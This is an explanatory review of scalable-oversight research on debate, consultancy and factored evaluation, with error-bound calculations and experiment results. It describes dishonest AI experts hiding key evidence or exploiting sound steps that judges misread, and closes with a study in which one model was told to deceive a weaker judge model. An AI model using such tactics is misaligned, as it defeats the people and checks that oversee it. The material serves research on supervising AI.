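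Ought's results give some reason to expect different people to make the same mistakes. In most of its false acceptances, the judges had overlooked missing evidence, and extra judges looking at the same screen would probably have overlooked it too. It might be better to show each extra judge a different part of the text.

### One large check or five small ones?

Splitting an argument gives judges more chances to make mistakes, but it should also make each judgment easier. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when the second effect outweighs the first. In their model, a person reviews a single claim by an AI model through a series of checks. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough checks pass.

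Two numbers describe each check. The first, *q*, is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly. The second, *c*, is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim is certain to fail if the person makes no mistake and the check exposes the fault, which happens with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*). So its chance of passing is at most

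1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

If a check exposes the fault in a false claim half the time when done correctly, and the person does it correctly 90% of the time, the claim passes at most 55% of the time. The 55% is the worst case, in which every mistake by the person lets the false claim through.

For a whole review, multiplying these numbers over all the checks gives an upper limit on the chance of false acceptance. For a true claim to be accepted, the person must carry out every check correctly and the AI model must give a usable reply each time. If *a* is the lowest chance of a usable reply from an honest model, multiplying *a* × *c* over all the checks gives a lower limit on the chance that the person accepts a true claim, and 1 minus that product is an upper limit on the chance of false rejection. Mistakes don't have to be independent for these limits to apply, but *q*, *c* and *a* must hold at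 every check, whatever happened in earlier ones.

Each extra check lowers the chance that a review accepts a false claim, but also the chance that it accepts a true one, so a review can have too few checks or too many. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a false claim passes a correctly performed check at most 20% of the time. The person performs the first check correctly at least 98.5% of the time and each later one slightly less often. Any review with two to eleven checks then accepts fewer than 10% of false claims and rejects fewer than 20% of true ones.

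Their main example is about matrices, which are grids of numbers. An AI model claims that multiplying one 20-by-20 matrix by another gives a third. The person has a calculating tool and can check this in two ways:

- In the full check, the person multiplies the two matrices and compares the result with the model's. Done correctly, this exposes any error, so *q* is 0.
- In the small check, the person picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the second matrix and then by the first, and compares the result with the column multiplied by the model's answer. If one entry in the model's answer is wrong, it changes the result only when the random column has a 1 in the matching place, which happens half the time. With several wrong entries, the check still exposes the error at least half the time, so *q* is 1/2.

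Zhang and colleagues aim for at most 5% false acceptance and 10% false rejection. They assume that the person performs the full check correctly 93.8% of the time and each small check about 99% of the time. They also assume that the model gives usable replies to 99% of the small checks.

| | One full check | Five small checks | One full check, assumed easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance, at most | 0.062 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
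| True acceptance, at least | 0.938 | 0.911 | 0.966 |
| Meets both targets | No | Yes | Yes |

Five small checks meet both targets, while the full check lets through slightly too many false claims. Four small checks would also let through too many false claims, and six would reject too many true ones. Five small checks still reject more true claims than the full check does.

The last column shows how much the results depend on the assumptions. Zhang and colleagues measure a check's difficulty by its load, which is how much the person must read and keep in mind. A load of *ℓ* multiplies the person's reliability by about e^(−*ℓ*/3.4). They assume a load of 0.20 for the full check. If the load is 0.10 instead, the full check meets both targets. Its limit on false acceptance is then almost the same as that of the five small checks, and it rejects fewer true claims.

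Nobody has measured any of these loads. The example assumes loads of 0.010 to 0.014 for the small checks, or 0.06 for all five. That is less than a third of the load of the full check, although the five together take three quarters as much arithmetic. The example also assumes that a fifth of the total effort is enough for the person to do each small check as carefully as they would do the full one. Both assumptions may be reasonable with a good calculating tool, but they largely determine the result.

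The limit for the full check is probably too pessimistic as well. The formula counts every mistake in multiplying two matrices as a possible false acceptance, but someone who makes such a mistake will usually get a result that doesn't match the model's and so reject the claim. Zhang and colleagues say they compare what each method can guarantee, not how often people would make mistakes.

The model also describes accepting or rejecting a single claim, whereas factored evaluation requires a choice between two answers. To apply the model to a pair, one would need to know how often both answers pass or both fail, and what the judge does in those cases.

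### A fault among a hundred requirements

The small matrix check is powerful because a single wrong entry affects half of all the possible checks. In most arguments, a single mistake doesn't affect so many of them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an AI model that produces a schedule for ten conference sessions, along with a claim that the schedule has no conflicts. The organiser can break this claim down into 100 requirements. Ten of them are that each session fits the times when its speakers and room are available. The other 90 come from the 45 pairs of sessions, since each pair must avoid clashing over a room and must also avoid clashing over a speaker.

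Suppose one speaker, Lee, has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, and the schedule has no other problems. An organiser who checks one requirement at random has a 1% chance of finding the conflict. The chance of missing it in *n* random draws is 0.99^*n*, which first falls below 5% at 299 draws.

The random method takes more draws than there are requirements because the organiser may draw the same one repeatedly. Without repeats, 95 draws would be enough, and checking the whole list once would find any fault if the organiser made no mistakes. But if the organiser carries out only 90% of the checks correctly, the random method needs 332 passed checks. It needs 1,663 if the organiser also draws only a fifth of the questions at random and uses the rest to follow up suspicions, because only the random questions have a guaranteed chance of finding the fault.

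If the organiser makes a mistake on one check in ten and each mistake leads to a rejection, a schedule with no conflicts also has practically no chance of passing all 332 checks.

An opposing expert can save nearly all of this work by telling the organiser to look at Lee's two sessions. The organiser then has to compare only two entries to see the overlap. An organiser who makes this comparison correctly 90% of the time has a 90% chance of catching the fault, and a majority vote of five equally accurate people judging independently would catch it 99% of the time. This also helps true answers, because if the experts dispute only one step out of 42, the organiser has to judge one step correctly instead of 42.

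This is the best reason to have a second expert, but it depends on the expert finding the fault. In an obfuscated argument, the honest expert can't find it and has to choose at random, as the organiser does.

The malicious expert can also choose which step to dispute. This makes no difference if judges' mistakes are random lapses, because judges are then equally likely to misjudge every sound step, but it matters a lot if certain sound steps look wrong to most judges. If one sound step in ten looks wrong to most judges, an honest answer with 42 steps will contain about four such steps, and has only about a 1% chance of containing none. A malicious expert who can predict the judges' reactions needs to find only one. The honest expert can try to explain the disputed step in smaller pieces, but some of those pieces may look wrong too.

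With a second expert, the final choice depends on how often judges go wrong on the worst step an opponent can find, rather than on how often they go wrong on average. Ought's film experiment doesn't measure this, because its judges rated every step.

### Ten findings that share an assumption

In the trees discussed so far, every step had to be correct. Many conclusions instead rest on several pieces of evidence that all support them, though none is decisive. Judges can then assess every piece correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion if they don't notice how the pieces are related.

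*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a plan to have AI systems do safety research on their successors. Ten research papers might each give some evidence that the next AI system isn't secretly pursuing its own goal. Together, they make the danger look very small if they are independent. But all ten may assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, and if that theory is wrong, they may provide no evidence.

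The difference can be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a judge starts out 50% confident that the system is safe, and each finding is four times as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. Ten independent findings would raise the odds of safety to about a million to one. Now suppose the findings share an assumption, and after reading all ten the judge still thinks there is a 20% chance that it is false. If it is false, the findings are not evidence either way and the judge should go back to 50%. The judge's confidence should therefore be about 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%, and an eleventh finding with the same assumption would barely raise it.

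A shared assumption has the opposite effect when every subclaim must hold. Four independent subclaims that are each 90% likely are all true 66% of the time. If all four depend on the same assumption, they may all be true as often as 90% of the time. The judge who combines the subclaims therefore needs to know how they are related and whether the conclusion requires all of them or only some.

Judges who each see only one step are badly placed to tell whether their doubts share a cause. For example, four quotations from a film review might each support a different subclaim about what the critic admired. If the critic was being ironic throughout, all four subclaims are false. A judge who sees one quotation may think there is a small chance of irony and rate the subclaim 90% likely to be true. The judge at the top receives four ratings of 90% and cannot tell that they all reflect the same doubt.

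Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of such links. AI systems may share training data and a training process, human reviewers may share biases, and research projects may share methods and assumptions. Shared training and shared biases could affect the judges as well as the evidence, so similar judges might all overlook the same link.

Comparing the findings two at a time won't always reveal a link either. Suppose you toss two fair coins and consider three statements: the first landed heads, the second landed heads, and the two landed differently. Knowing whether one statement is true doesn't help you guess either of the others, but if you know whether two of them are true, you can work out the third. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of research papers can be related in this way without any two of them being correlated.

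They conclude that existing methods for splitting up hard judgments don't handle linked evidence well. Debate, for example, usually turns a claim into a chain of deductions, whereas assessing safety requires combining many uncertain findings. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator does have to give the probability that several subclaims are true together, but it still needs some way to work that out.

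An AI system could pick out a few key papers so that people have fewer links to understand, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people would then have to trust its choice. In factored evaluation, a malicious expert making that choice could pick ten findings that share a hidden weakness.

The honest expert could respond by naming the assumption and asking the judges to assess it directly. The judges would then have one question to answer instead of ten, and the judge at the top would know how much weight to give the ten findings. This requires that the expert has noticed the assumption and that the format lets the expert object to the evidence as a whole. Ought's film experiment did not allow such objections.

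## Does questioning experts help when the judge cannot read the text?

Researchers working on debate later ran the tests closest to Ought's album game. In these tests, a judge chooses between two answers to a question about a story, and people or AI models who have read the story argue for each answer. Unlike a judge in factored evaluation, this judge sees the whole exchange.

These tests take their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. According to *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), even people with strong incentives to be right couldn't answer the questions reliably when they had only 45 seconds with the text. The experimenters usually keep only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Since the stories are obscure fiction, general knowledge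 is of little use to the judge.

### Arguments that didn't help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published the earliest of these tests in April 2022, in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers, right or wrong, in at most 500 characters plus one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, and it was five times as large for wrong answers because those are harder to defend.

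The 194 judges were online workers who could look at the story for only 90 seconds. With the story alone, they were right between 63% and 70% of the time, depending on how the experimenters had picked the wrong answer. Adding the writers' quotations raised accuracy to between 72% and 74%. Adding their arguments as well didn't improve it further, and accuracy was between 68% and 72%. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

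One possible explanation was that each writer had worked alone, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the other side's argument. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this in October 2022 by paying other writers to attack the existing arguments (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*). One question was about an alien ship carrying off some people. The right answer was that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer added that the masters are bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This point is decisive, but no short quotation can prove it. Ought had the same difficulty with film reviews.

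This time there were 16 judges, the better-performing half of a trial group. They had five minutes for each decision and could decline to answer. With quotations but no arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. With arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experimenters then changed the rewards so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14%, with or without arguments.

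### Taking the story away

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, November 2023) reported the first positive result. The only parts of the story that the judges saw were the quotations the experts chose to reveal. The experts were people, mostly from New York University's debate team. In each round, an expert could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could then ask questions, had to state how likely each answer was, and decided whether to continue.

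Judges competed for the best average score. If *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round, the score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*.

Before the deduction for extra rounds, a judge who is 80% confident scores −0.32 if right and −2.32 if wrong. Under this scoring, judges do better on average by giving honest probabilities than by bluffing.

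Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is right half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed just 3.5% of the story. The evidence for the difference in accuracy is moderate (*p* = 0.04), and the comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy months after the experiment began.

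Consultancy is a fairly direct test of questioning, because the judge has no other way to expose a dishonest expert. Dishonest consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge had not gotten the key evidence out of the expert. Careful questioning sometimes worked, but Michael and colleagues expect it to get harder with larger bodies of evidence and with experts who are better at hiding things.

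In February 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, reported a larger test with AI models as the experts. For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions, and a copy of the model that hadn't read the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates had three rounds, and a program checked every quotation against the story. In the main test, 21 human judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. AI models also judged. These are the accuracies for people and for the best AI judge:

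| | No arguments | One expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 60% figure for people comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so comparing it with 78% or 88% is rougher than comparing those two figures with each other.

### Why did debate start to help?

The biggest change between the experiments was in what the judges could see. Parrish and colleagues measured how much arguments help judges who already have quotations for both answers and some time with the story. The later experiments measured how much a second expert helps judges who have only the experts' claims and the quotations the experts choose. Debate could easily be very helpful to the later judges even if it was useless to the earlier ones.

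The later results therefore don't overturn the earlier ones. Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues gave human judges both sides' quotations without the arguments. Khan and colleagues tried this with an AI judge, which was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate when arguments were added, and least accurate with arguments alone. Arguments gave the dishonest side more room to mislead. This agrees with what Parrish and colleagues found in people. In addition, 81% of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations.

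Genuine quotations were available in all four experiments, so they can't explain why the results differ. But they are probably necessary for debate to work here at all. Khan and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater who could make up quotations could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

The skill of the debaters also mattered. Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as an expert, and judges did no better when two copies debated (78%) than when one acted as a consultant (80%). The model debated poorly, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for people. It was also poor at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant defended the wrong answer but only 74% when it defended the right one. Debate did better than consultancy when Khan and colleagues used a newer model, refined its instructions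 and picked its most persuasive arguments.

Training may also have made the judges better. Khan and colleagues started with 30 people, let them practise for a week on easier questions with the answers shown, and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations. These judges then played a game that teaches people to state accurate probabilities. Michael and colleagues' judges took turns as debaters and learned the right answer after every debate. By contrast, the judges in the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues were online workers who earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents if they were right. None of the experiments varied training on its own, so we can't say how much it contributed. Individual judges did differ in accuracy, and the better half of Michael and colleagues' judges were each right in at least 90% of human debates.

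Michael and colleagues also suggested that they did better than Parrish and colleagues because their own judges could ask the debaters questions. Khan and colleagues tested that directly.

### Judges were no more accurate when they could ask questions

Khan and colleagues ran their debates in two formats, and each judge took part in both. In one, the judge read a finished debate and chose an answer. In the other, the judge could write a message after each of the first two rounds, which both debaters saw before they continued. Judges could use the message to ask for clarification, raise a sub-problem or question one debater. They were equally accurate in the two formats. Khan and colleagues call this surprising, since questions let judges steer a debate towards whatever they are most unsure about. The AI judges, however, all became less accurate when an AI model put questions to the debaters.

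The human judges had very little room to improve by asking questions. People who could read the stories answered 89% of a broader set of hard QuALITY questions correctly, and Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 92.5% for their own selection. Khan and colleagues' judges already scored near 88% when they read the debates without asking questions. If each of the four formats in the main test (debate and consultancy, with and without questions from the human judge) got a quarter of the 953 judgements, the margin of error on a difference between two formats would be about six percentage points. The actual margin would be somewhat wider, because the same 21 people judged the same 47 questions. The result is evidence against a large benefit from questions, but the test could have missed a benefit of three or four points, which is most of the improvement that was possible.

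The judge's questions may also add little in a debate because the opponent is a better questioner. The opponent has read the story and knows where the other side's case is weak, while the judge has to guess. In consultancy, only the judge can challenge the expert, and AI judges did become more accurate over more rounds. Khan and colleagues suggest that further questioning made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant. But even in consultancy, questioning often failed. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the dishonest consultant never revealed the key evidence. (In some of these, an AI model had asked the questions and a person only made the final choice.) The judge then couldn't tell whether the expert was honest or hiding something.

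The debaters' own limits are another possible reason. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often when the story contained one that would have shown which answer was right. A judge's request for the right passage doesn't help if the debater can't find it. Honest debaters rarely seem to have ignored the judge. That contributed to only 5% of the debates judged wrongly, although this figure includes debates in which the judge couldn't ask anything.

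A question could even help the dishonest debater by revealing what the judge is worried about. This might explain why AI judges did worse, but Khan and colleagues didn't test it.

In factored evaluation, another judge settles the replies to each sub-question, but Khan and colleagues' judges had to sort out the debaters' competing replies alone. Suppose a judge asks whether the story mentions bounty hunters. If one debater says that it hints at them and the other says that it doesn't, the judge is hardly better off than before. A separate judge might be able to settle the point by asking further questions. The experiment tested whether people who haven't read the story can improve a debate by asking questions, but not whether their questions become more useful when somebody else settles the replies.

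The studies also differed in what judges had to go on if they didn't ask questions. Khan and colleagues' judges still got up to 900 words of argument and quotation from debaters who had read the story. Ought's judges started with two short answers and had to ask for everything else, so without questions they could only guess. They also had six chances each to ask, while Khan and colleagues' judges had at most two.

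Even so, the result counts against a version of factored evaluation that relies on the judge's own ideas. Ought's participants struggled to find good questions, and here trained, well-paid judges gained nothing measurable from asking theirs. The result is more encouraging for a version in which the experts look for the evidence, because the debaters brought out enough for 88% accuracy without any guidance from the judge, which fits Shah's weak assumption.

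### Seeing both sides or hearing replies

A second expert gives the judge evidence for the other answer and also attacks what the first expert says. Sub-questions are largely a way of making such attacks, so it matters which of the two does the work. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated them in September 2024. They trained a small AI model to argue about QuALITY stories, and trained a version of GPT-4-Turbo to judge, using the decisions of human judges from the two earlier projects. The judge couldn't see the story or ask questions. They compared four formats on 433 questions:

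| Format | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One expert's case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, by experts who never saw each other's | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, by experts who could reply to each other | 77% |

Debate beats a single consultant by nine percentage points, seven of which come before either debater replies to the other. Hearing a case for each answer adds four points, and reading the two cases side by side adds another three. Replies add the remaining two points, or about nine questions out of 433.

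Even those two points may have nothing to do with replies, because the debate and consultant models were trained differently. During training, the debate model came to quote nearly twice as much of the story, while the consultant model came to quote less and repeat itself more. Arnesen and colleagues also ran single-round debates, which allowed no replies, and the judge was just as accurate as with two rounds.

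The replies may have been poor. In a sample debate about why a family is travelling through space, each debater begins the second speech by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words. A judge who hasn't read the story learns almost nothing from these accusations. Arnesen and colleagues accept that either the debaters failed to refute each other properly or the judge didn't benefit from the refutations.

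Other results are consistent with this. Parrish and colleagues found that counter-arguments did not help their human judges. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges did best after one or two rounds of debate, and that more rounds didn't help even the strongest judge. Debaters in that format couldn't respond to each other until the second round.

The evidence from debates between people is more favourable to replies. In a quarter of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a false claim. In 21%, the honest debater hadn't responded to the opponent. The possibility of a reply might also help even when nobody replies, because an expert who expects an attack has a reason to avoid claims that are easy to refute. The human debaters gave the judge slightly less quoted evidence per round than the consultants did,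 yet judges were more accurate in debates. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could trust a claim more when a well-informed opponent hadn't challenged it. An experiment that only removes the second speech could miss this effect.

If most of the benefit comes from quotations from both sides, many of these questions don't need a tree of sub-questions, because a judge could read the quotations and choose. But this depends on how much the judge can read. Ought's film judges, with at most 200 characters of quotation on each side, were right only 65% of the time, though they were rating single claims. Factored evaluation is meant for questions where the relevant evidence is far too long for one person to read, and a debate that fits on two pages can't show how well the method would work on those questions.

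### Is 88% good enough?

An accuracy of 88% falls short of the consistency Ought wanted. At that rate, the judge would answer four independent sub-questions correctly only 60% of the time.

Setting aside uncertain judgements can improve accuracy. In the debates without questions, Khan and colleagues discarded every judgement with less than 75% confidence. This kept 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. By my arithmetic, they were right on about 77% of the rest. This is quite useful for training an AI system, because a developer could give no reward on the doubtful questions. About one in 17 of the remaining judgements would still be wrong.

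Judges' confidence predicted their accuracy less well in Michael and colleagues' study. When judges were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. Judges of human debates scored −0.89 on average, compared with −1 for someone who always said 50% and never asked for another round. A judge who was right 84% of the time and always reported 84% confidence would have scored about −0.63 before the deduction for extra rounds, which accounts for at most 0.14 of the gap. Khan and colleagues' judges tended to be underconfident. Their practice with probabilities may have helped, but the two groups of judges also faced very different debaters.

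Voting raised accuracy in debates further, to between 95% and 98%, when Khan and colleagues combined up to six judgements per question and gave more weight to confident judges. There were only 47 questions, so 98% means about one mistake and the exact figure doesn't mean much. Still, the gain is much larger than panels of similar AI models usually get. This may be because each judge read a freshly generated debate, so a bad choice of quotations in one debate didn't mislead the whole panel. Khan and colleagues couldn't tell whether voting mainly corrected the judges' mistakes or the honest debaters' mistakes.

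These figures also depend on how hard the dishonest side was trying, and the evidence on this is mildly encouraging. In a tournament among 20 versions of AI debaters, Khan and colleagues found that the AI judge picked the right answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped more in defending the truth. With a single consultant, more persuasion led to more mistakes. Arnesen and colleagues saw a similar pattern after training their models. Judge accuracy rose by about four points as the debaters improved, but showed no clear trend for consultants.

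This is the opposite of the drift that people worry about when training against a weak judge, but picking the best of 16 arguments is a much weaker search for the judge's blind spots than a long training run. The models had also been trained to be honest, and when Khan and colleagues assigned them a wrong answer, they often conceded, even when instructed not to. Khan and colleagues reduced this by rewording the instructions and choosing plausible wrong answers, but they say it is unclear whether debate would work with models that are inclined to deceive. Michael and colleagues' human debaters had no such honesty training, but they may have missed dishonest strategies that a stronger expert would find.

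Later work has extended these experiments more often than it has repeated them. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also hides a QuALITY story from a judge who sees only the debate, but its judge is an AI model. Carro and colleagues, whose own work did not hide a text from the judges, reviewed the field in October 2026. The newest hidden-text experiment with human judges that they cited was the one by Khan and colleagues. For human judges, the finding about judges' questions therefore still rests on one group of 21 judges and 47 questions.

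Researchers' expectations about how far the results will carry over have changed since 2024. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the main difficulty as designing experiments that imitate the gap between people and an AI system far more capable than they are. Hiding a story from the judge creates only an information gap. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues gave weak AI judges questions with no hidden text, debate did not significantly improve on asking those judges directly.

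## What if the judge lacks the knowledge to follow the subject?

A judge who can read everything the experts read may still be unable to assess it. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad study of judges in this position, using AI models as both judges and experts. They took 128 questions from each of nine existing tests and gave the judge two options per question, the right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. In three tests, only the experts could see the article behind the question, much as in the debates about stories. Five had no hidden article and covered mathematics, logic, common misconceptions, a range of college subjects and the science questions in GPQA. The ninth combined text with images, which the judge could also see.

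Gemini 1.5 Pro played the experts, and the judges ranged from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. On the five text tests with no hidden article, judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. That comparison is generous to debate, since the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. It is harder for debate to beat a judge who never hears from the experts and simply answers the question:

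| Judge | Accuracy after a debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the experts. Debate helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro little or not at all. The one positive result is also weak evidence, because four independent comparisons would produce at least one *p*-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time even if debate made no difference to any of the judges.

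When judges couldn't see the article, debate helped all of them except Gemma 7B, because the experts could quote from it. A judge that already has all the material can gain only from reasoning it couldn't have produced itself, and it must be able to tell when that reasoning is sound.

Kenton and colleagues also tested letting the expert pick its own side. On the text questions with no hidden article, it picked the right answer 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would score 84% while accepting every wrong answer. The expert convinced judges who heard no opponent about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges much better at spotting the expert's wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. Overall accuracy stayed about the same for the strongest judge and fell for the weaker ones. Adding an opponent may still be worthwhile for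 training, where accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one.

### When does a critic help?

In May 2026 Elasky and colleagues tried to work out why debate helps some weak judges and not others. In their setup, an AI model solves a problem and argues for its solution. Another copy of the model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and gives its reasons. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. For comparison, the judge also decides with the solver's arguments but no critic. Neither the solver nor the critic has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, so this baseline is fairer than ordinary consultancy.

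The test questions were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out from a few examples how to turn one grid into another. A computer can check answers to both kinds of question, so it is known which answers are correct.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which stops a judge from doing well by approving everything. Let *P* be the share of approved solutions that are right and *R* the share of right solutions that the judge approves. The score for right solutions is then

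F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The score for wrong solutions uses rejections in the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge that approves every solution has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 41%, because its score for wrong solutions is zero.

| Task | Experts | Judge | Experts solve alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
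| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

Three pairings improved clearly, while the other two showed no significant change. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge simpler instructions, because the judge then did better without a critic. In all three pairings that improved, judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right ones about as often as before. This is a better result than in the earlier experiments, where judges who became more cautious also doubted right answers.

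Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the problem and the solution. The judge must also check the criticism instead of summarising it as testimony.

Whether a pairing succeeded depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at marking solutions. In the three successes it was, and the critic's help brought the judge's score within three points of the critic's own. In the two failures, the critic and the judge marked about equally well, so the judge had nothing to gain from the critic's help. All the expert models were better at marking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage doesn't explain why only some pairings succeeded.

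To measure checking, Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, judges checked in at least 88% of transcripts, with or without a critic. With a critic, checking fell from 82% to 31% in the gpt-oss pairing and from 67% to 53% in the smaller Qwen pairing.

The judges who checked less did not become less accurate, because the critics whose opinions they repeated marked about as well as they did. A dishonest critic could have misled them easily, but nobody in these experiments told the critic to deceive or rewarded it for winning. We can therefore learn little from the results about malicious experts, except that some judges stop checking as soon as somebody offers them an opinion.

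Telling every judge to reason for itself may not help either, because checking probably helps only judges who are good enough at it. Kenton and colleagues found that accuracy stayed the same or fell when they asked their judges to reason step by step before deciding. They suspected that weak judges were relying on their own poor reasoning and ignoring the experts' better reasoning.

Elasky and colleagues call their account a hypothesis, and five pairings are too few to settle it. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so we can't tell from the data whether one condition matters without the other. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones, so general ability might explain the whole pattern.

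The puzzle results are still encouraging, because Gemini 3 Flash gained 14 points even though it could solve only one puzzle in eight. A critic can show that a proposed rule doesn't fit one of the grids, or name an input that makes a program fail. The judge can check such an objection without being able to solve the problem, and doesn't need years of study to understand it. But a layperson judging a dispute in quantum chemistry may not understand the objection at all.

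Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first message. Further rounds of argument changed very few verdicts, and in preliminary runs with the larger Qwen model, letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect. Khan and colleagues had found the same with people who couldn't read the story.

### Questioning an expert on harder subjects

Zhang and colleagues report simulations that come closer to asking sub-questions, some of them from earlier work by Sedoc, one of the three authors. An AI expert answers a question and lists subclaims that the judge can check. The judge, also an AI model, can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the weakest part of the argument and wait for a reply. The expert may change its answer under questioning, so the judge's acceptance counts only if the expert never changed its answer.

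The simulations used questions from GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by specialists.

| Test | Expert | Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |
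| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 (57%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) |

Both tests used Sonnet as the expert and Haiku as the judge. On GPQA Diamond, 94% of the answers that Haiku accepted were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, only 15% were, compared with 22% of the answers it didn't accept. That difference could be chance, but Haiku's approval was clearly not a useful sign that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judge may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check the difficult claims and challenged only the ones it partly understood. If so, a judge can get a reply to every question it asks and still never ask about the part that is wrong.

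GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better on the same exam, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is a knowledgeable judge. As the expert on GPQA Diamond, it got 190 of 198 questions right at the first attempt. The pair's result shows that a knowledgeable judge who asks questions can judge well on very hard subjects. It is unclear how much the questions helped, because the simulations don't show what the judges would have decided without them.

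Zhang and colleagues also tested deliberate deception on GPQA Diamond. They gave Sonnet the right answer to each question and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku, which didn't know about this, accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that the judge was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), a difference that could easily be chance.

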